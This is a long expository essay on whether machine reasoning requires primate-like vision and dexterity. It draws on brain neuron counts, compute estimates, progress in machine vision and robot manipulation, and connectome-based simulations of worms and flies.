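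The cortex grew unevenly. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compared brain scans of 29 chimpanzees and 30 people. Part of the frontal lobe was four times as large in people, while the main areas for movement and touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. So most of the cortex added in the last 6 million years was not for movement or touch.

### Two ways to read a short last step

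One interpretation is that reasoning is easy, because apes needed only more of the same brain tissue, mostly outside the areas for movement and touch, to evolve into animals that can do algebra. If so, developers could reach human reasoning mainly by making a general learning system larger, without reproducing an ape's vision and dexterity.

The other interpretation is that the ape's brain was the hard part to evolve. It could already recognise objects, plan a route, judge what a rival was about to do and guide a hand, and tripling its size was worthwhile only because it did these things so well. On this view, the speed of the expansion doesn't show that the abilities it added could work without the older ones.

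The amount of search in each period doesn't settle the matter. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, for a total below 10^18. Allowing that many neurons for the whole time since the split from chimpanzees gives:

10^18 neurons × 6 × 10^6 years = 6 × 10^24 neuron-years

Shulman and Bostrom's total for all animals is 10^25 neurons for 10^9 years, or 10^34 neuron-years, so the last step took less than a billionth of it. The total includes insects and many other animals that are not our ancestors, but somebody rerunning evolution would not know in advance which branch to follow. That billionth covers only the work left for someone who already has an ape's brain, which a developer who skips the older abilities does not have.

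The second interpretation is also a weaker reason to build vision and dexterity first than it appears. The hard part of an ape's brain may have been a method of learning and planning that the ape used for everything, including finding fruit and swinging between branches. Developers would then have to reproduce the method but not the fruit-finding. We can't tell from evolutionary history which possibility is right, because evolution never produced a reasoning animal without senses and a body. Language models come closer to testing this. Their success in mathematics favours the first interpretation for at least some kinds of reasoning, though they learned from text written by people who had the whole primate brain.

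### Where the neurons are

According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the brain has 86 billion neurons. About 80 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, and 19 per cent, or about 16 billion, are in the cerebral cortex. Fewer than a billion are in the brainstem.

Elephants show that a brain's total neuron count is a poor guide to reasoning ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only about 5.6 billion, roughly a third as many as a person's. They suggest that the large number in the cerebellum is linked to specialised senses or movements, and the trunk is an obvious candidate. If the trunk does account for most of these neurons, it uses more than a whole human brain contains.

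Researchers can find many of the cortical areas for seeing, hearing, touch and movement because they are laid out as maps. For instance, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in a visual area. In *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022) scanned people while they watched moving patterns, listened to sounds or moved one part of the body at a time. The researchers identified 117 mapped areas: 57 visual, 34 auditory, 20 for touch and 6 for movement. Together they covered 47 per cent of the neocortex.

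| Share of the cortex | Humans | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 20–30% | 50–54% |
| Touch | – | 11% |
| Hearing | – | 3% |
| All mapped areas for senses and movement | 47% | – |

*Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* gives the human figure for vision and puts the macaque's at about half. *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* gives the more detailed macaque figures. Movement takes up less of the cortex than vision does, at least in monkeys. In marmosets, for example, the motor areas make up 5.7 per cent of the cortex and the visual areas 38.1 per cent, according to *Establishing neuroanatomical correspondences across mouse and marmoset brain structures*.

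The human cortex is much larger than the macaque's. Vision takes up a smaller share of it because the other areas grew more, not because people have less visual tissue. If vision takes up a quarter of the human cortex and the neurons are evenly spread, it uses about 4 billion neurons, compared with 6.4 billion in a macaque's entire brain.

These percentages are a rough guide to what a reasoning machine could do without. A mapped area may also help with thought, and Sereno and colleagues criticise the common assumption that areas with maps can't support higher-level cognition. Some of the unmapped cortex surely helps people see and handle things. The cerebellum is no easier to set aside. Herculano-Houzel finds that across mammals its neurons increase in step with those of the cortex, which suggests the two work together.

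### What leaving regions out would save

Suppose developers could nevertheless remove all these regions without harming reasoning. The table starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and assumes that every neuron takes the same amount of compute to run.

| What the developers leave out | Neurons remaining | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1 × 10^15 |
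| Visual cortex (a quarter of the cortex) | 95% | 9.5 × 10^14 |
| All mapped cortex | 91% | 9.1 × 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 20% | 2 × 10^14 |
| Cerebellum and all mapped cortex | 11% | 1.1 × 10^14 |

Removing the visual cortex lowers the compute estimate by a twentieth, and removing everything on the list lowers it by a factor of nine. But Carlsmith's range for the brain's signals spans a factor of 10,000, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and even the larger cut would only shift it to about 10^12 to 10^16. The uncertainty over whether a synapse needs 1 or 100 FLOP per spike is also larger than a factor of nine.

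Different assumptions about neurons don't change the result much. Neurons are not evenly spread, and *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports that in one owl monkey the main visual area had about twice the neuron density of the main motor area. If all the mapped areas were twice as dense as the rest of the human cortex, the most drastic cut would leave 8 per cent of the neurons instead of 11. If cerebellar neurons needed almost no computing because they are so small, the cortex would account for nearly all the computing, and leaving out its mapped areas would save about half of the total.

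The reduction in compute also comes where developers need it least, since on Carlsmith's central estimate it means using part of an H100 chip instead of a whole one. Lifetime training compute would fall by the same factor of nine, from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23.

### Data, search and engineering

Developers could save much more on things that a neuron count leaves out, such as data. Robot recordings are still far scarcer than text. The cortex's areas for touch and movement may be fairly small, but collecting enough experience to train a machine to do their work could take most of a project's time.

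Experiments on physical skills are also slow. Suppose a team wants to compare a thousand designs for a learning program, and each needs a month of practice. More chips can speed up practice at proving theorems, but practice at handling real objects would take a thousand robots a month, or one robot 83 years. The team must also build hands that can survive the practice, with sensors that can distinguish a firm grip from a crushing one. A team that wants only an artificial programmer does not need to run these experiments or build this hardware.

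How much search a team avoids by leaving out vision and dexterity depends on what the brain inherits. If Byrnes is right that one learning method serves the whole cortex, the team must discover that method anyway, so the omission saves practice and hardware but hardly any research. If Zador is right that skilled sight and movement depend on inherited circuits, the team avoids a long search for those circuits, even if they would need only a twentieth of one chip to run.

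## How far machines have matched primate vision and dexterity

Engineers have been trying to reproduce vision and dexterity since the 1960s, and their results show the difficulty more directly than neuron counts do. Machines now recognise objects in photographs about as well as people do, but they still handle most objects more slowly, and much less reliably in places they have not seen before.

### Recognising objects

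The big change in machine vision came through ImageNet, a competition in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program had five guesses per photograph. In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet failed on 15 per cent of them, while the runner-up, which looked for features that people had chosen by hand, failed on 26 per cent. In 2015, the best network failed on less than 4 per cent. A person who had studied the categories failed on about 5 per cent, but the test is harsh on human vision because the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

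People did better in a 2020 comparison by Shankar and colleagues, who gave five volunteers much longer training. On categories of objects, excluding animals, the volunteers beat the best network by 4 percentage points on the first set of photographs and by 10 on a second set, which other researchers had collected in the same way. The volunteers did equally well on both sets, but every network did worse on the second.

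Networks and people differed more on altered pictures. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, networks trained on ImageNet mostly labelled it an elephant and people labelled it a cat, because the networks relied more on texture than on shape. Later networks have closed much of this gap. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and 90 people on pictures that were blurred, noisy, colourless or reduced to sketches. The best networks, which had trained on far larger collections of images, matched or beat people on most of these alterations, but they still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. Rhesus monkeys, by contrast, found the same pictures difficult as people did, Rajalingham and colleagues reported in 2018. None of the networks they tested reproduced this pattern.

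In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to name objects could predict about half the variation in the recorded responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. The better a network named objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. But in 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that some of the most accurate networks predicted these responses worse than older networks did.

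Machine vision still fails in some ways that would be very strange in a primate. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. A model that is excellent at naming what is in a photograph may be poor at working out where the camera was, as o3's score on MMSI-Bench suggests.

### The computing behind a monkey's vision

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who wrote *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, compared the computing that goes into a monkey's vision with the computing that goes into a network's. He uses a lifetime anchor, counting everything the brain computes on the way to maturity as training. For a person, he assumes 10^16 FLOP/s for thirty years, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, which comes to 10^25 FLOP. An owl monkey's brain has about a hundredth of the capacity and matures ten times faster, and Cannell assigns a tenth of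 it to the visual cortex:

10^25 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10^21 FLOP

The network is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. Training went through the collection 32 times, at about 10^11 FLOP per image:

4 × 10^8 images × 32 × 10^11 FLOP = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

The two totals are almost equal. Cannell ranks CLIP's vision between an owl monkey's and a person's. He concludes that the brain has no secret method of seeing, and that a network trained with a similar amount of computation will see about as well.

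Such close agreement is partly luck. Carlsmith's range for the human brain would put the monkey's total between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Cannell's estimate of the visual cortex's share may be too low, since vision takes up about half of a macaque's cortex and Cannell says the cortex has most of a brain's synapses. His figure for CLIP may also be too low, because it roughly covers running the network on each image, and training usually takes about three times as much compute.

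CLIP also does only part of a monkey's visual work, since it matches pictures to descriptions and doesn't guide a hand. Cannell estimates that recognising objects takes only about a tenth of an animal's visual neurons. If so, a monkey learns the same task with about 10^20 FLOP, and CLIP needed 13 times as much. He expects networks to do as well on the other visual tasks, but a ranking based on naming things can't establish that. CLIP also learned from captions written by people, which monkeys don't have. One critic complained that machine vision has no expectations about what should appear a moment later, a criticism that applies to CLIP but not to V-JEPA.

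The comparison doesn't have to be precise to be useful. Even if CLIP took a hundred times as much compute as Cannell estimated, that would still be about 18 orders of magnitude less than the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected estimate for rerunning evolution. Engineers reproduced object recognition without anything like evolution's search.

### A hand that solved a cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program chose which faces to turn, and a neural network learned how to turn them by practising in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The researchers kept changing the simulated cube's size, weight and friction so that the real cube would fall within the range the network had practised on.

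The real hand solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60 per cent of attempts, but the hardest scrambles in only 20 per cent. It relied on cameras and position sensors and had no sense of touch, and its skill was limited to a single object. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team two years later. AlexNet's methods spread to nearly every problem in vision within a few years, but the methods used to solve the cube did not spread to a comparable extent.

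### What a hand feels

A small calculation shows what a camera misses. A glass weighing 300 grams pulls down with a force of about 3 newtons. Two fingertips pressing on opposite sides can hold it only if

2 × μ × N ≥ 3

where N is the force from each fingertip and μ measures how much friction there is between skin and glass. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs 7.5 newtons, and a video of the two grips could look the same. Pressing as hard as possible every time would solve the problem for a hammer but would crush a paper cup.

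People keep hold of an object by feeling when it starts to slip. Brooks explains how in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, drawing on fifty years of research into touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of these, Merkel cells, respond to gentle indentation and convey shape and texture. Others, Meissner corpuscles, detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slide, so the person can tighten their grip before it falls. Deeper receptors respond to vibration and to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling. People also predict how much force they will need from what an object seems to be made of, and quickly adjust when they are wrong.

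Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The experiment shows how much fingertip sensation contributes, but it doesn't prove that a machine without it could never do such a task, since she did light the match and many robots are also about four times slower than people. However, she could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which many robots can't, and she had learned to handle matches with her sense of touch intact.

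### Brooks's case against learning from video

Several companies hope to train robots mainly on video of people at work, but Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. Their hope is plausible because training on huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, vision and language. In all three cases, though, he argues that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, a technique from telephone engineering. Convolutional networks go back to a design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models work on text, which people invented to preserve speech. But nobody has developed a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch.

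He also doubts that they are teaching the right thing. Most robot programs learn a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's next action. A person seems to follow a plan, such as picking up a match, turning it and striking it, and uses touch to adjust each stage.

The argument about prepared data is weaker than the one about missing data. The version of CLIP in Cannell's comparison learned to see with much less built-in visual structure than Fukushima's design, but the images it learned from contained the information it needed. A video of someone loosening a nut doesn't show how hard they are pushing, and a network can infer that only when there are visible clues, such as a bending finger or whitening skin.

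Brooks has a commercial interest in the matter, since his company's wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for investment. He has also spent decades selling robots that had to work. He points out that the simple two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the most common robot hand, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, a problem that better training data won't fix.

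### The robot makers' answer

Some companies have since added touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, which feed the same network that moves its joints. The sensors can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that the start-up Sunday collects training data from people wearing gloves that copy the shape and sensors of its robot's hands and cost about $200 to make. The gloves are an early version of the recording technology that Brooks says is missing, although their few sensors capture far less than the 17,000 receptors in a human hand.

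Figure is also betting on quantity. Its *Introducing Index* says that people upload 30 minutes of video every second to an app that pays them to film their chores. That comes to 43,000 hours a day, before Figure filters out poor and repetitive clips. At this rate, recording the 100,000 years of video in Goldberg's comparison would take about 56 years, and the company says it is on a path to collect a hundred times as much. But nearly all of this is the kind of data that Brooks thinks is inadequate.

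Most of these companies use a robot foundation model, which learns from large and varied data before learning any particular job. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the approach to Google's RT-2 in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it to produce robot movements. Physical Intelligence likewise built π0.7 from a Google language model with four billion parameters and a smaller network that generates the motion. Many robots therefore learn language before they learn to move, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended in 1990. Generalist, another start-up, instead trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical work.

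### What the companies have measured

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed robot demonstrations for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. The first three rows of the table come from their review. The companies themselves produced the success rates.

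| System | Task | Training data | Success | Speed compared with a person | New to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Hours not given | 95% | About a fifth on simple items | A new home, in a separate demonstration |
| Google DeepMind | Lacing a shoe | Hours not given | Not given | About a quarter | Not shown |
| Dyna's DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | Hours not given | 99.4% | About 60% | Not in this test |
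| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (April 2026) | Folding T-shirts with an industrial robot | No folding data from that robot | 80% | Not given | The robot body was new |
| Generalist's GEN-1 (April 2026) | Several simple tasks | Over 500,000 hours, plus about one per task | 99% | Not given | Not shown |
| Sunday's ACT-2 (July 2026) | Folding laundry | Glove recordings and robot practice, hours not given | 99.1% | Not given | Homes and garments |
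| Generalist's GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Ten simple tasks | One demonstration of each, after general training | 59% | Not given | The tasks were new |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Making beds, folding towels, tidying | Index, plus task training elsewhere, hours not given | 56% | Not given | 30 homes and their contents |

The high scores and the low ones measure different things. GEN-1's 99 per cent is an average over simple tasks that it had practised, up from 64 per cent for the previous model, according to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*. Helix 2.5 had to complete an entire chore in a stranger's house. Long chores are hard because errors accumulate. In a demonstration in January, Figure's robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. If each action succeeded 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruined the chore, the chance of finishing would be:

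0.99^61 = 0.54

To finish the task 99 times in 100, the robot would need to succeed at 99.98 per cent of its actions. This calculation overstates the accuracy needed, because real robots can often recover from a mistake, but it explains why Generalist, according to The Robot Report, expects some jobs to need a success rate above 99 per cent. The dishwasher film gave no failure rate, and the dishes were plastic.

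Figure's September test is the most informative of the company results because it included a comparison. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, under blind evaluation. A robot with the same hardware and task training, but without the general training on Index, succeeded in only 9 per cent. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. A difference this large is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in unfamiliar places. The test provides little evidence about fine touch, since bedding and towels don't require precise handling.

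Physical Intelligence had pursued the same goal with much less data. Its *π0.5* (2025) introduced a model that learned household work from about 400 hours of mobile-robot recordings, along with other kinds of data. Rivière and Denain report that after training in around 104 homes, the model could tidy bedrooms in new ones, but often failed on the first try.

Robots have also become faster at learning. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a person demonstrating a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. The robot then tried the task with no further training and succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Training on five minutes of data raised this to 83 per cent. Li describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. The tasks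 were short and simple, but earlier robots generally could not learn such tasks from one demonstration, as people can.

It is hard to tell how new a task is to a model with so much training. π0.7 put a sweet potato in an air fryer, and its makers found only two training episodes in which a robot closed one. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data also included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The model succeeded 5 per cent of the time without step-by-step instructions and 95 per cent with them, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), so for the air fryer, deciding what to do next was a bigger obstacle than moving the arm.

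### Evidence from outside the companies

Regular commercial use is a stricter test of robots than a demonstration. Rivière and Denain found robots in such use where the owner could arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets, at close to human speed, in an area closed to people. Interviews with roboticists suggested that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. BMW reports that a Figure robot moved over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at one of its factories, or about one every 50 seconds. In furniture assembly, Rivière and Denain found that robots had managed only parts of the task and that a person had to drive the screws.

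Robotics has no widely accepted benchmark like ImageNet, so outsiders can rarely compare one company's robot with another's. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an independent test from November 2026, run only in simulation, in which general-purpose language models control a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

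OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results fit the order Moravec's paradox predicts, but they also show that reasoning can partly replace physical training. A model that writes its own control code after five attempts can press the right keys in an unfamiliar room. But grasping a plate or a heap of clothes requires continual small corrections that are much harder to write as code. Robots trained on such tasks do better at them, so the test mainly shows that skill in language and programming doesn't yet transfer to difficult grasping.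 Errors in the simulated cloth and friction could also make the tasks harder or easier than real ones.

Walking may be easier for robots than handling objects because it requires less precision, a reason unrelated to evolution. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without trouble when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

### Is dexterity following the course that vision took?

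Robot dexterity is in several respects developing as vision and language did. General training now beats training on a single task. Toyota Research Institute compared the two in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the model with general training did at least as well on nearly every task. More data also helps. In one set of experiments, success rose steadily as researchers increased the robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. GEN-1's improvement is weaker evidence that data helps, because Generalist also changed its algorithms.

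Progress in dexterity most resembles progress in vision for jobs in which a camera can capture nearly all the information the hand needs. Folding is the best example. A robot can pinch a towel with a simple gripper, see whether it has hold of it and be a centimetre or two out without spoiling the result. If outsiders confirm Sunday's score in unfamiliar homes, folding is close to solved, although the company admits that its robot can't yet vacuum or fasten a zip reliably. There is little evidence of similar progress in jobs that depend on force and slip, such as using a key, inserting a connector or freeing a corroded nut. The demonstrations that exist are mostly slow or limited to one object. Dexterity is therefore following vision in some jobs, and Brooks may still be right about the others.

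Better experiments could measure that remainder. For example, a company could train two copies of a robot on the same hours of work, one with touch data and one without, and test both on tasks with towels and keys. Brooks should expect touch to make a large difference with the keys. If the robot without touch caught up with more training, he would be wrong about what video lacks.

How much more data Helix 2.5 would need to become reliable depends on how quickly its failure rate falls as data grows. It failed 44 per cent of the time. If ten times as much data halved the failure rate, reaching 1 per cent would take nearly 300,000 times as much data, more than anyone could collect. If ten times as much data cut failures to a tenth, 44 times as much would be enough. 爱范儿 reports that Figure found a predictable relationship between data and performance, like the one in language models, but predictable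 improvement can still be too slow to be useful.

Another sign to watch is whether robots still need fine-tuning for each application. As late as October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invited customers to upload data from their own robots and adapt the company's models to each application, whereas a plumber can work in a new kitchen without new training. Robots need a test that is as hard to prepare for as ImageNet's, whose organisers kept the answers to the test photographs secret. Outsiders would choose the homes and the jobs, allow no practice there, and publish every attempt and how long it took.

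## What simulated animal brains have reproduced so far

Robot makers have to collect a lot of training data to teach a machine to move. An emulation could do without this training, because the wiring of an animal that already walks and feeds should contain those abilities. Nobody can try this with a primate yet, but researchers have mapped much smaller nervous systems and run them as programs, some in simulated bodies. When a simulated animal walks, however, viewers can't tell from a video whether the walking comes from the copied wiring or from parts that the researchers trained or wrote by hand.

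### Why the worm is unfinished

John White and colleagues published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that carry current directly from one neuron to another. Forty years later, nobody has simulated a worm that can do everything a real one does, including finding food by smell and remembering which smells came with food.

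Much of what the map leaves out is still unmeasured. Most worm neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells that share no synapse. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

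Modellers could estimate the missing values from recordings of living worms, but according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, the existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm. One of the larger sets covers about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, sampling around 150 neurons per worm 1.7 times a second. Combining data from different worms is also risky, because even animals of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

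Simeon and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how much data a purely statistical model would need. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring between neurons. The networks could predict neural activity about 20 time steps (roughly 14 seconds) ahead. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that continued, predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) ahead would require recordings from more than 8,000 worms.

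### Two simulated worms

The best-known attempt to simulate a complete worm is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Sarma and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project joined a model of the nervous system to a model of the body in fluid or gel. The simulated worm could crawl, but it could not react to what it touched because signals passed only from its neurons to its muscles. The project's builders also had to borrow values for many ion channels from other species.

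BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in December 2024, closes the loop between brain, body and environment. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a model of all three together. It represents 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 kinds of ion channel. The simulated worm has 96 muscles, and it senses an attractive chemical and zigzags towards it.

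The team took the list of connections from the connectome, then adjusted the connections' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. It checked five neurons individually against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. After this fitting, the correlations between pairs of neurons still had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing the synapses and gap junctions made the worm crawl forward less well, so the wiring contributes. But BAAIWorm omits more than half of the neurons and was tuned to match the data, so it cannot show that wiring alone is enough.

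Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* argues that the tools to complete such a simulation now exist. The most direct proposal, from Haspel and colleagues in 2023, is to stimulate every neuron and measure how the others respond. Thousands of hours of these experiments would supply the information missing from the 1986 map.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but the wiring alone has explained more of its behaviour. When the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of it. They gave every neuron the same simple equations:

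τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it. The voltage decays toward rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds, and the input decays with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. The neuron spikes and resets when v reaches −45 millivolts. Each spike raises or lowers g in each receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, depending on the sending neuron's transmitter. If all the input arrives at once, a resting neuron needs spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

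*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shiu and colleagues took all these values from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts. They set that one so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). The model was robust to a 30 per cent change in the value.

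Shiu and colleagues then used the model to predict which other neurons would take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. When they tested the predictions on living flies, most were correct. This is the strongest evidence so far for the emulation view, because the researchers had fitted only one number and the experiments could have shown the predictions to be wrong. However, the evidence covers only short paths from a sense to a movement, and the simulated brain had no body and no activity until it was stimulated.

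### A fly with a body

Researchers usually simulate a fly's body with NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints based on an X-ray scan, or flybody, which can also fly. Their standard controllers are hand-written or trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly connectome as its architecture but learns to move the body through training.

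In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to pieces of banana, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. Beside the fly was a glowing model of a brain captioned "simultaneous brain emulation", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

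Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The team, which included Shiu, had connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, a program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them controlled turning and another controlled forward speed. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The team chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, and called the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the virtual fly did. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons descending from its brain, and it also has a nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which the model lacked.

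The fly's wiring may therefore have influenced when it walked, ate or cleaned itself, but not how it moved its legs. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. Researchers at the University of Washington illustrated the point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network between them to imitate recordings of real flies. Although worms have no legs, the combined model walked like a fly.

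Their experiment shows that lifelike walking is not evidence of a faithfully simulated brain if a trained network controls the legs. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not run the obvious comparison of replacing the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled network. Another suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, in which case the wiring mattered somewhat.

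More demonstrations followed the release of a male fly's connectome later in 2026. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined videos of virtual flies that seemed to play computer games. Most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had been overtrained on one music track and made little use of visual input.

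### Shuffling the wiring

Minnick and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a simulation of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and Shiu's equations unchanged. They first tested the simulation without a body, on 15 pathways whose roles are known, using success criteria they had written down beforehand. They repeated each test on a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven of the 15 pathways worked as they do in the animal and failed in the shuffled network.

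The model's failures are easy to explain. Sugar neurons on the mouthparts act on MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, through relay cells that supply about 350 (7.6 per cent) of its 4,608 input synapses. Sugar neurons on the legs act through only about one synapse, so the model does not respond to sugar on the legs, although a real fly extends its proboscis. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump has only 13 chemical synapses onto the jumping muscle's motor neuron, too few to make the motor neuron fire in the model. In a living fly, most of the signal passes through electrical connections called gap junctions. The pathway worked when the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.

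The researchers then put the network into NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that had to avoid walls and find sources of odour. With the network's real wiring, the fly reached 95 per cent of the sources, compared with 18 per cent when the wiring was shuffled. When the researchers replayed the same leg commands with the senses disconnected, it reached 2 per cent. The fly's navigation appeared to depend on both wiring and senses.

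A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found a simpler explanation. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right and turned the fly. The network supplied one number, which set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. His version reached 22.8 of 32 sources, fewer than the original, but only 6.2 after shuffling. With the turning rule switched off, the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. He then fixed the number at +1 for every network:

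| Network, with the number fixed | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning centre removed | 24.8 |

Minnick and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not show that the connectome computed the turn. But a reader of their abstract would probably conclude, wrongly, that the wiring steered the fly. Shuffling the wiring is a good test only if the researchers also check what the task required of the shuffled network.

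### What a whole nervous system does in a body

Muñoz Arias also ran his own experiments on the complete nervous systems of a female and a male fly, adding engineered parts only where a behaviour failed without them.

| Behaviour | Female | Male | Parts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | Yes | Yes | None |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | In one direction | In both | None |
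| Rhythmic activity within a leg's circuits | About 3 legs of 6 | About 5 of 6 | Neurons without spikes, and a steady command |
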